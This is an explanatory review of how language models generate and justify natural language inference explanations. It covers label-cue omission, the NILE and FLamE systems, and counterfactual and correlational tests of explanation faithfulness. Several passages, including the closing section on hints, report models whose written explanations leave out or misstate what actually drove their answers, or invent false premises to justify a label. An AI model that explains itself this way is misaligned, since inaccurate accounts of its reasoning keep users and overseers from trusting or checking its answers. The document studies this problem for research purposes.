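Suppose the neglected word is "if". With "if" in the prompt, the cue's first token has a probability of 0.40 and a full stop has 0.60. Without it, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. Greedy decoding on the full prompt picks the full stop and leaves out the cue. The contrastive scores are ln(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39 for the cue and ln(0.60 / 0.90) = −0.41 for the full stop, so the method picks the cue. To avoid picking very improbable words, it considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

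The table shows the share of exactly correct answers in the 2025 experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat. MemoTrap includes proverbs that the model must complete with an unusual ending, and NQ-Swap contains texts that contradict well-known facts.

| Test | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Overshadowing, synthetic | 20.8% | 46.8% |

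In the 2024 experiments, contrastive decoding lowered the hallucination rate by 11.2% to 39.4% in relative terms, but more than half the answers were still wrong in all three tests. Simpler remedies did less. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt sometimes raised the hallucination rate, and chain-of-thought reasoning changed it by only a few percent.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) found that when overshadowing eased during training, attention heads that focused on the distinguishing words appeared in the part of the network responsible for the answer. When overshadowing worsened, some of those heads dropped out of that part.

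None of these experiments measured label cues, but NLI data can have the same kind of imbalance. McCoy and colleagues found that MNLI examples supporting the word-overlap shortcut outnumber those contradicting it by about eight to one, so P is about 8. An average E-HANS pair has 13.2 tokens, so if the label depends on a single word such as "if", L is about 13. A model trained on such data could easily overlook that word and leave it out of its explanation.

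However, overshadowing poorly explains the published E-HANS errors. HANS has equal numbers of entailment and non-entailment pairs, and most of the example explanations contain an unnecessary "we do not know" rather than lacking a necessary one. The generator may add this phrase because many non-entailment templates may share it, while explanations for entailment take several forms. It could then default to the phrase when it doesn't recognize a sentence.

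### Giving the generator the label

If the difficulty lies in classification, one solution is to give the generator the label. For their system NILE, Kumar and Talukdar trained a separate GPT-2 generator for each of the three labels, using only explanations for that label. The entailment generator always explains entailment, so it doesn't need to select between templates for different labels. RoBERTa then processes the pair with each of the three explanations and predicts a label.

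The table compares NILE with the rebuilt explain-first system and with a simpler system that predicts the label from the pair alone and then uses the explanation from that label's generator. Five people judged the first 100 SNLI explanations, and three of them also judged the first 100 MNLI explanations. An explanation counted as correct only if the label was correct too.

| System | SNLI label accuracy | Correct SNLI explanations | MNLI label accuracy | Correct MNLI explanations |
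|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 86.2% | 71.2 | 56.1% | 22.7 |
| Label first, then its explanation | 91.5% | 81.4 | 79.3% | 47.7 |
| NILE | 90.7% | 82.4 | 72.9% | 45.7 |

On SNLI, the two systems that give their generators a label produced about ten more correct explanations than the explain-first system. But among examples with a correct label, all three systems produced correct explanations 90% to 93% of the time. The improvement therefore came from fewer wrong labels, as one would expect if classification was the problem. On MNLI, the explain-first system produced correct explanations for 47% of the correctly labeled examples, compared with about 70% for the other two, so the separate generators also helped in other ways there.

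NILE's classifier could still ignore the content of the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label. An early version's accuracy fell only from about 92% to 88–90%. It had probably learned to recognize from the wording which label an explanation supported, then used the sentence pair to check whether that label was right. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the explanation had the right form but belonged to a different pair. With shuffled explanations, accuracy then fell to 32–35%, about the same as guessing.

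A single generator can also take the label as part of its input, but it may ignore it. Veerubhotla and colleagues discourage this with masked-label regularization. During training, they hide the label and reward the generator for being uncertain about the explanation. Its uncertainty at each token is the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. The total loss is

loss = −log p(e | x, y) − λH(e | x)

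where y is the label, H(e | x) is the entropy per token with the label hidden, and λ is 0.0001. If the generator gives the cue a probability of 0.9 without seeing the label and one alternative 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. At 0.5 each, it is 0.69. The entropy term therefore discourages the generator from choosing the cue on the basis of the sentence pair alone, and the ordinary loss trains it to choose correctly when the label is present. The term also applies to names, which the pair does determine, so too large a λ could interfere with copying.

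They measured the effect by giving the generator every possible label for an input and counting how often all the explanations differed. On e-SNLI, this share was 76.8% for a model that wrote the label and explanation as one string. Supplying the label as input raised it to 97.8%, and the regularization raised it to 99.4%. On ComVE, a dataset about statements that defy common sense, the regularization raised the share more, from 69.9% to 84.8%.

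Different explanations aren't necessarily better. Veerubhotla and colleagues trained a final model on the generator's output. When the generator had used the regularization, the final model's e-SNLI explanations were less useful to a second model for predicting the final model's labels. The score fell from 6.01 to 4.54, although the average over three datasets rose slightly.

The main drawback of supplying the label is that the generator will justify any label, including a wrong one. Kumar and Talukdar give "A dog is a cat" as an example of what an entailment generator might write for a pair that isn't an entailment. Veerubhotla and colleagues also found faulty reasoning when they supplied a wrong label, but they consider such explanations desirable because they show why the model made its prediction. In their system, however, a separate model supplies the label, so the explanation can only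 justify it. Justifying a wrong label, whether it is supplied or taken from memory, usually means distorting the premise, so supplying the label can prevent missing cues but encourage inventions. It also removes a warning sign, since the explanation for a wrong label will contain the cue that a reader expects.

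## What a faulty explanation does to the prediction

In an explain-then-predict system, the harm from a faulty explanation depends largely on the explanations used to train the classifier. Human explanations nearly always contain the right label cue, so a classifier trained on them learns to follow the cue and keeps doing so when a generator gets it wrong.

### Training on human explanations, testing on generated ones

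Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, measured how much this mismatch hurts prediction. They trained GPT-2 to write explanations without receiving the label, and BERT to predict the label from the input and an explanation. Besides e-SNLI, they used ECQA, a set of commonsense questions that each have five answer options and human explanations of why an option is right or wrong. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

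| Explanations in training | Explanations in testing | e-SNLI | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 89.8% | 33.8% |
| human | human | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| human | generated | 84.4% | 25.3% |
| human, then generated | generated | 86.6% | 46.0% |

The classifier trained on human explanations did worse with generated ones at test time than a classifier with no explanations. On ECQA, its accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing. Further training on generated explanations recovered the loss on ECQA, but only 2.2 of the 5.4 points lost on e-SNLI. The ECQA baseline was also weak compared with the 65.9% that Kunz and colleagues cite for a larger model.

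A small calculation shows what the further training can repair. Suppose there are two labels, and the sentence pair alone gives entailment a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The explanation then contains a cue for non-entailment. If such cues are right with probability r, and their errors are independent of the pair, the odds become

new odds = old odds · (1 − r) / r

In human explanations, r might be 0.99. The odds of entailment then fall to 0.09, a probability of 8%, and the classifier switches to non-entailment. In generated explanations, r might be 0.8, which gives odds of 2.25 and leaves entailment with a probability of 69%. A classifier trained on generated explanations learns the lower value of r, but it can't learn from that training which cues are wrong.

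Kunz and colleagues also trained BERT only on generated ECQA explanations. It scored 52.2% with human explanations, which it had never seen, and 40.6% with generated ones, so unfamiliar wording was not the main obstacle. But 52.2% is still far below 94.5%, so it had apparently learned to discount good explanations along with bad ones.

In the paper, a second GPT-2 generator, which also learned to predict the label, made up more material on ECQA than the first. For a question about a disappointed archaeologist, with the answer "painful memories", it produced "a person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". Raters found valid reasoning in 10.7% of its explanations, compared with 28.5% for the first generator. Yet BERT's accuracy after further training was 46.8% with the second generator and 46.0% with the first.

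Kunz and colleagues suggest that stray words such as "embarrassed" may hint at other answer options, but they did not test this. The second generator had also learned the labels, so its wording may carry information about them that human raters don't notice. On e-SNLI, each generator added new information in fewer than 2% of its explanations, so we can learn little about NLI from this result.

### One explanation for every label

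In FLamE, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 16 examples per label and used it to generate an explanation for every possible label, as NILE does. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, then read one of the explanations and filled a gap between the premise and the hypothesis with "yes", "no" or "maybe". During training, it also received explanations for wrong labels and still had to give the right answer.

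At test time, the system picks the label with the highest score across all the explanations:

ŷ = argmax_y max_y′ f(y | x, e_y′)

Here e_y′ is the explanation GPT-3 wrote for label y′, and f is RoBERTa's score for label y given that explanation. With three labels, there are nine scores. The predicted label can differ from the one the explanation was written for. For the premise "if the essayist smiled, the photojournalist avoided the programmer" and the hypothesis that the essayist smiled, GPT-3 wrote "we do not know" in its explanation for entailment but not in the one for non-entailment. RoBERTa correctly predicted non-entailment from the explanation for entailment.

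The table shows accuracy with the larger GPT-3 model, Davinci. The FLamE figures come from combining RoBERTa's scores with those of a version that reads no explanations.

| System | e-SNLI | E-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no explanations | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| RoBERTa filling the gap, no explanations | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3, explanation before label | 50.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-3, label before explanation | 70.1% | 55.7% |
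| FLamE, one explanation written without a label | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| FLamE, an explanation for every label | 84.3% | 71.9% |
| FLamE with human explanations | 94.5% | 100% |

FLamE beat the best baseline by 5.7 points on e-SNLI and by 1.2 points on E-HANS, where Zhou and Tan's earlier classifier had lost accuracy. When GPT-3 generated explanations without a label, even FLamE fell below the baselines.

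The gain on e-SNLI depended on what RoBERTa had trained on. With human explanations alone it scored 78.2%, no better than without explanations, and adding GPT-3's explanations for the correct labels didn't change the score. Only the two versions that also trained on explanations for wrong labels did better, at 83.4% and 84.3%. This fits the results of Kunz and colleagues, since a classifier has to train on bad explanations to learn when to discount them. On E-HANS, however, training on human explanations alone was among the best choices. The five versions ranged from 65.7% to 71.9% on E-HANS, and the paper reports the highest, so a gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence.

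A later test weakens the E-HANS result further. An instruction-tuned Davinci model prompted with the training examples, without explanations, reached 85.7% on E-HANS. It reached 76.2% on e-SNLI, where FLamE still scored higher.

### Bad logic, good cues

Three of the paper's authors rated the explanations for 20 examples in each condition. "Logical consistency" means that the explanation supports the true label, given the premise. "Correct template" means that it contains the right kind of cue, such as "implies" for entailment.

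| Davinci's explanations | Logical consistency | Correct template |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, written for the true label | 45.0% | 95.0% |
| e-SNLI, written for a false label | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| e-SNLI, written without a label | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| E-HANS, written for the true label | 42.0% | 76.9% |
| E-HANS, written for a false label | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| E-HANS, written without a label | 51.6% | 28.3% |

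The raters compared the template with the label GPT-3 had been given, so an explanation for a false label scores well if it contains the cue for that label. The paper doesn't explain how they scored explanations that GPT-3 wrote without being given a label, though they may have used the true label. The 66.7% and 28.3% are therefore hard to compare with the other figures.

The explanations written without a label had slightly better logic than those written for the true label, but FLamE did worse with them. With only 20 examples, the difference in logic could be chance, but the comparison gives no evidence that better reasoning is what helped RoBERTa.

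To find out what did help, Zhou and colleagues took the explanation behind each prediction and replaced its nouns and its verbs ending in "-ing" with random ones. For example, "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working". When RoBERTa was given only the altered explanation, 4.5% of its predictions changed on e-SNLI and none changed on E-HANS. The verbs in E-HANS are mostly in the past tense, so the test replaced little there besides the nouns for people.

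The replacement introduces a sailor who isn't in the premise but leaves phrases such as "not know" in place, and these were apparently enough for the classifier to predict the label. If the classifier had followed the reasoning, the sailor should have disrupted its prediction. For this classifier, an invented person does no harm to the prediction as long as the cue phrase is right.

There is a gap in this argument. RoBERTa also reads the sentence pair, so its predictions would stay the same if it ignored the explanations altogether. The missing test is the reverse one, which would keep the nouns and change the cue. Two other results make it unlikely that RoBERTa ignored the explanations on E-HANS. Swapping in explanations from other examples with the same label, which can change the phrasing as well as the names, altered 11.5% of predictions there. The errors point the same way:

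| E-HANS predictions | Share of test set | "Not know" generated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| FLamE right, RoBERTa without explanations wrong | 5.2% | 100% |
| FLamE wrong, RoBERTa without explanations right | 4.0% | 15% |

In one of the spoiled cases, the premise is "the artisans thanked the writer and the worker" and the hypothesis is "the writer thanked the worker". The explanation for non-entailment should end with "we do not know whether the writer thanked the worker", but GPT-3 wrote "but the worker thanked the writer". That explanation mentions only people from the premise, but it lacks the cue. FLamE misclassified the pair, which RoBERTa could classify correctly on its own. This is much better evidence that missing cues do harm than Zhou and Tan's experiment provided.

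On e-SNLI, the content did have some influence. After the replacement, with the unaltered explanations for the other labels still available, a different explanation scored highest 45.2% of the time, but the predicted label rarely changed with it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may not be the only signal RoBERTa extracts. They also think GPT-3's explanations pass on some of the larger model's information about the pair.

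### A false explanation as a warning

RoBERTa's prediction may not depend on whether an explanation is true, but a person or a program can check whether it is. Ye and Durrett asked how much such a check reveals about the answer. In their synthetic task, a model reads short statements such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle", "Danielle is a student", "James hangs out with Thomas" and "Thomas is a plumber", and must say who hangs out with a student. A correct explanation consists of the two statements that lead to Mary, so a program can check it word for word.

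When InstructGPT answered first, whether the explanation was factual matched whether the answer was correct in 89.6% of cases. From the published percentages for the 250 questions, one can work out the counts:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual explanation | 120 | 9 |
| Nonfactual explanation | 17 | 104 |

Answers with factual explanations were correct 93% of the time, compared with 14% for answers with nonfactual ones. An explanation's consistency matched the answer's correctness in only 57.2% of cases, because the model wrote consistent explanations for nearly all its answers, right or wrong.

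The design of the task explains most of this. Suppose the model answers "James". No true pair of statements supports that answer, so a consistent explanation has to include the false statement that Thomas is a student. In ordinary NLI, a wrong label is often easier to defend without a false statement, because a bad explanation can repeat part of the premise.

The later model text-davinci-002 did better. When it answered before explaining, its answers were correct 81.6% of the time and its explanations were factual 83.2% of the time, with 95.8% agreement between the two. It still made false statements about a handful of short sentences.

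Ye and Durrett used the check to choose among InstructGPT's five most probable answers. Taking the first one with a factual explanation raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The method works only on tasks where a program can recognize a false explanation.

For e-SNLI they used a rough substitute, the share v of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise. A small calibrator, trained on up to 128 labeled examples, combined it with the model's label probabilities p:

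p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

W and b are learned parameters. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%. Most of the gain came from recalibrating the probabilities, which alone gave 65.4% without v. With only 32 labeled examples, v didn't help.

The remaining three points are weaker evidence about factuality than they seem. In this formula, v adds a fixed amount per unit to each label's score, whichever label the model predicted. It can make neutral more likely whenever the overlap is low, but it can't reduce confidence in whichever label was predicted. Label cues such as "may not be" are usually absent from the premise, so v could partly reflect whether those cues are present.

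Not all newer models give worse explanations when their predictions are wrong. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared explanations for correct and incorrect predictions about whether two records describe the same thing. Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful when the prediction was correct, by 0.47 on the paper's measure, though worked examples in the prompt cut the difference to 0.09. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 there was almost no difference. Faithfulness isn't factuality, so this doesn't contradict Ye and Durrett, but it does mean one shouldn't assume that bad explanations go with bad answers. The existence of an explanation isn't a good sign that the answer is right, either. According to *EVADE* (2025), language models wrote explanations for every or nearly every label of an NLI pair, which human annotators don't do.

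### Explaining before or after the answer

When InstructGPT explained before answering on the synthetic task, it could write two true statements that didn't answer the question and then guess. This seems to have happened often. Its explanations were factual 72.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% when it answered first, but they were consistent with its answer only 64.8% of the time, compared with 95.2%. When it explained first, factuality matched correctness in only 66.5% of cases. The order therefore affects both which fault appears and how useful the explanation is as a warning of a wrong answer.

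It also affects accuracy. These are Ye and Durrett's results for e-SNLI:

| Model | No explanations | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Explaining before predicting lowered InstructGPT's score by 15 points but raised text-davinci-002's by 6.5. The 6.5-point gain is uncertain because text-davinci-002's results varied by several points depending on which examples were in the prompt.

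When a model explains before it answers, mistakes in the explanation can affect the label, but the model can also use the explanation to work out the answer. Which effect is larger should depend on how much reasoning the task requires. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic, where an explanation is a procedure that produces the answer. An NLI explanation mostly gives a reason for a judgment the model could have made directly.

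Generating an explanation before the answer can improve or harm the prediction. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) had vision-language models pick a statement, and moved the answer ahead of the reasoning. This changed 39 of 500 predictions by a 7-billion-parameter model, correcting 29 and making 8 correct ones wrong. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more, and when it answered first it beat the larger model reasoning first. Running out of output length was not the main cause. In a third model, 3.2% of the reason-first outputs ended before giving an answer, but excluding them hardly changed the comparison.

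*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite when a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. A prompt that made the model reason in a set structure helped, but the benefit disappeared when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

The form of the explanation may matter too. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four multimodal models to classify images and write increasingly formal explanations. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% when the models had to write statements in a formal logic, a difference of about 15 predictions out of 416. Explanations that named the features separating one class from another still tended to go with correct predictions.

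### Whether generated explanations help now

Generated explanations help on some tasks. For NLI, the gains are clearest when a stronger model generates an explanation of the sentence pair and a weaker classifier, trained on such explanations, is given it as input.

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, gave four BERT-type classifiers explanations of the pairs they had to label. The classifiers received the same kind of explanation in training and testing, which avoids the mismatch that Kunz and colleagues found. On 840 e-SNLI examples, explanations from GPT-4o mini raised average accuracy by 19.4 points over no explanations, while human explanations raised it by 29.0. Explanations from Gemma 2 produced the smallest gains, under 9 points. On a set of health claims, generated explanations did better than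 human ones.

Some of this gain probably comes from GPT-4o mini's own ability to classify most e-SNLI pairs. Its explanations can reveal its chosen label to a classifier trained on fewer than 700 examples. The researchers told the explainers not to hint at the label, but it is hard to explain a label well without hinting at it.

In their 2026 comparison, Dhaini and colleagues put explanations only in the worked examples of a prompt, so the model had to answer each new question without one. The table gives accuracy averaged over GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, with six examples per prompt.

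| Task | No explanations | Model's own | Human | From GPT-4o mini | From o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| ECQA | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgment | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

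The large gains are on sarcasm and Boolean expressions. Prompts with explanations also require the model to explain its own answer, and this chance to work through the problem may account for part of the gains. On e-SNLI, even human explanations made no real difference, and generated ones lowered the average.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With o3-mini's explanations, GPT-4o mini's score on e-SNLI rose from 82.3% to 85.2%, while Llama 70B's fell from 73.5% to 43.5%. One possible reason is that e-SNLI was the only task where GPT-4o mini and o3-mini were instructed not to hint at the label, so their explanations may have lacked the cues that helped RoBERTa so much in FLamE. Nobody has tested this by running the same comparison with the cues left in.

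In a further e-SNLI test, explanations that didn't fit their examples were worse than none. Accuracy was 73.7% without explanations, 76.2% with matching human explanations added to the same examples, and 65.6% when those explanations were shuffled among the examples. With GPT-4o mini's explanations, accuracy was 74.3% when they matched and 58.1% when they were shuffled. Shuffling can put an explanation of a contradiction next to the label "entailment", so both the content and the cue may be wrong. The test can't show which of the two lowered accuracy.

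Dhaini and colleagues scored the faithfulness of a model's own explanations in two ways. On e-SNLI, choosing the most faithful explanation by either score changed accuracy by half a point or less. The two scores also disagreed about roughly half of all explanations across the six tasks.

Checking how an explanation affects the model's answer looks more promising. In *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), annotators write an explanation for each of a few typical model mistakes and revise it until the model, given the explanation, answers that question correctly. GPT-4o mini then condenses the 4 to 11 verified explanations into short advice, which goes into the prompt for every new question. The table shows the average change in accuracy for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

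| Material for the advice | Counterfactual questions | School mathematics | Following instructions while reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified explanations | +8.66 | +1.55 | +11.99 |
| Unverified explanations | −2.49 | −8.31 | −0.50 |
| Correct solutions only | +0.34 | −2.11 | −0.25 |

People wrote the verified explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified ones, so the table doesn't show whether the difference comes from the checking or the author. A fair test would have GPT-4o mini revise its own explanations until they passed verification. Verification also shows only that an explanation leads the model to the right answer on one question, not that the explanation is true. Verification alone wasn't enough to raise accuracy on every task. When Avsian and colleagues put the verified explanations into the prompt without condensing them, accuracy rose by 2.22 points on the counterfactual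 questions but fell by 5.96 in mathematics and by 2.34 in following instructions.

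## Testing explanations by inserting words into the input

An explanation written after the label can't have influenced the label, but it may still correctly describe what did. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls this explanatory faithfulness and distinguishes it from causal faithfulness, which requires the prediction to depend on the explanation. Testing explanatory faithfulness requires knowing at least one real cause of the prediction. In a large neural network the causes are usually unknown, so researchers create one by inserting words into the input.

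### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as the counterfactual test. It has three steps:

1. Insert a word or a short phrase into the input.
2. See whether the model's label changes. If it doesn't, try another insertion.
3. If the label changes, look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appear, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

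In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that "Not all men are tall". Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changed the label to "contradiction". The new label is correct because the man's suit is black, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the color.

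Atanasova and colleagues tested T5 models in four set-ups, which varied in whether one model or two produced the label and explanation, and in whether the generator received a label. To find insertions, they trained another T5 model to fill gaps in a text so that the text fitted a given label, and then gave this model a label other than the predicted one. They tried four candidates at each of four random positions. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines both kinds of insertion and gives the set-up with the highest total for each dataset.

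| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the label | Of those, insertion missing from the explanation | Share of all test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.31% | 55.03% | 37.04% |
| CoS-E | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |
| ComVE | 61.80% | 83.98% | 51.90% |

The other set-ups had somewhat lower totals, down to 31.05% on e-SNLI and 48.62% on CoS-E. No set-up was consistently the most faithful.

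Atanasova and colleagues stress that the totals don't estimate how often a model's explanations are unfaithful. Trying more insertions would expose more items. The unfaithful explanations are also of the edited inputs, so the explanations of the original inputs may have been accurate.

The models may also leave out some words because their vocabulary is limited. On e-SNLI, 54% to 60% of the explanations left out random words that changed the label, compared with 41% to 53% for words from the trained editor. Atanasova and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the random words are rarer in the dataset. If so, the T5 models may have had a milder form of the problem that Zhou and Tan's generator had with unseen nouns.

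An explanation can leave out the deciding word and also be false. The premise "Two women having drinks at the bar" contradicts the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar". When the editor inserted "together" before "at a bar" in the hypothesis, the model's prediction changed to entailment, and its explanation was "Two women are three women".

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

In their second test, Atanasova and colleagues check whether the stated reason is enough to produce the same label. They build a new input from the explanation and give it to the model. This is possible on e-SNLI because so many explanations follow templates. For example, they turn "Just because X does not mean Y" into a new input with X as the premise and Y as the hypothesis.

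For example, a premise describes people talking in front of a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered "neutral", explaining that "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". This explanation provides a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model labeled the new pair entailment and called one sentence a rephrasing of the other. The original pair is neutral because the premise doesn't say that anyone is about to go to work, but the explanation doesn't mention this.

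The test could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI inputs, because X and Y had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. It found unfaithful explanations for 7.7% to 9.7% of all test items, or roughly 17% to 24% of those it could rebuild. On ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that defies common sense, the test replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. It could rebuild every input this way, and it found unfaithful explanations for 22.7% to 40.3% of them.

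An explanation that gives only one of two reasons the model needed together will fail this test. A failure therefore shows that the stated reason was not enough by itself, but the model may still have used it.

### Indirect effects and repeated inputs

An inserted word can also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. If "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", the explanation about height would be faithful. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and expect it to be rare, but they did not test it. They argue that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because adding it changed the label.

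Siegel and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. A model that repeats its whole input as the explanation gets a perfect score because it always mentions the inserted word, but its explanation doesn't show which words mattered. A useful explanation also has to leave out the words that didn't matter, and the counterfactual test doesn't check this.

The test also counts an insertion only if it changes the predicted label. With two labels, an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't, although its effect is far larger.

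### Correlating influence with mentions

Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems with the correlational counterfactual test. It measures an insertion's influence by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

With two labels, this is 0.02 for the change from 49% to 51% and 0.48 for the change from 1% to 49%. The test then calculates the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the insertion, coded as 1 or 0. The score is high only if explanations mention influential insertions more often than the others. An explanation that always repeats the input gets no credit, because its mentions don't vary with influence. (Strictly, the correlation is then undefined.)

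Siegel and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 models with 20 worked examples in the prompt. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and kept the 20% of insertions that a language model scored as most natural. The table gives the results when the model produced the label before the explanation. "Unfaithful" is the share of label-changing insertions that the explanations left out.

| Model | e-SNLI, unfaithful | ECQA, unfaithful | e-SNLI, correlation | ECQA, correlation |
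|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 30.4% | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4% | 28.6% | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.3% | 24.1% | 0.411 | 0.083 |

The ECQA explanations are more faithful by the original test, but they reveal almost nothing about which words mattered when measured by the correlational test. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

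The order of label and explanation had no consistent effect. On e-SNLI, all three models had higher correlations when they gave the label first, while on ComVE they had higher correlations when they explained first. On e-SNLI, therefore, explanations better reflected what influenced the label when they came after it and could not have influenced it themselves.

### A simpler correlation and its weakness

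The correlational test needs a model's label probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the distance with a yes-or-no measure of whether the label changed. This version is called phi-CCT because the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is called phi.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, and 20 of them change the label. The explanation mentions the inserted word in 12 of those 20 cases and in 16 of the other 80.

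| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Label unchanged | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The hit rate is 12/20 = 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 16/80 = 0.20. Phi is

φ = (12 · 64 − 8 · 16) / √(20 · 80 · 28 · 72) = 640 / 1,796 = 0.36

The original counterfactual test uses only the top row, where the explanations leave out 40% of the label-changing insertions. If the explanations repeated the whole input, they would leave out none, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both be 1.

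Phi also has a weakness, because it depends on how many insertions change the label. If the hit rate stays at 0.60 and the false-alarm rate at 0.20, phi is 0.41 when half the insertions change the label, but only 0.10 when one in a hundred does. Random insertions rarely change the label; on ComVE, only 1.4% changed Qwen 2.5 72B's prediction. When changes are this rare, false alarms lower phi much more than misses do, which favors short explanations.

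The same paper's second measure, F-AUROC, avoids this. The researchers ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each. They plot each pair of rates as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and add the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly.

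The explanations in the example give the single point (0.20, 0.60) and an area of 0.70. Suppose longer explanations from the same model have a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. Their phi is 0.32, slightly lower than before, although the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.40 in both cases. With both points on the plot, the area rises to 0.76. The model therefore gets a higher F-AUROC because it can write both kinds of explanation.

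Siegel and colleagues proved that a model can get a perfect score on the original test even if its mentions of inserted words are unrelated to those words' influence on its predictions. Given enough data, such a model can score no more than 0 on either correlational test and 0.5 on F-AUROC. A model therefore can't do well on those three tests by simply repeating the input, but it could still learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since all the inserted words are one or the other.

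### Results for 75 models

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, with between 0.5 and 110 billion parameters where the size is public. They used 20,000 insertions for each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. The phi coefficient explained 92% of the variance in the probability-based correlation across models and settings, while the original counterfactual test explained 9%. Researchers can therefore usually do without label probabilities, but a model's score on the original test poorly predicts its score on the newer ones.

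Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely.

Even one of the largest models could leave the word that changed its prediction out of its explanation. In one example, the premise mentions an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation still relied on the sweeping, which it now said implies being outdoors, and didn't mention "greyish".

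The trend with size could arise even if larger models have no better access to their own reasoning. On ordinary common-sense tasks, an accurate model mostly relies on the words a person would rely on. If it has also learned to write explanations that people find plausible, it will mention those words anyway. Siegel and colleagues make this point and suggest testing models on tasks where the best clue is one the models have been told to ignore. They did not run such a test, and the models in their study date from early 2025 or before.

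Single-word insertions also miss overlapping reasons. If the premise already contains a sufficient reason for the label, adding a second changes little, even if the model uses both. Siegel and colleagues (2024) mention a more basic objection, that such tests may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

### Hints as inserted causes

The inserted words can also be a hint that suggests an answer, which is often a hard reason to defend. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with establishing this method in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

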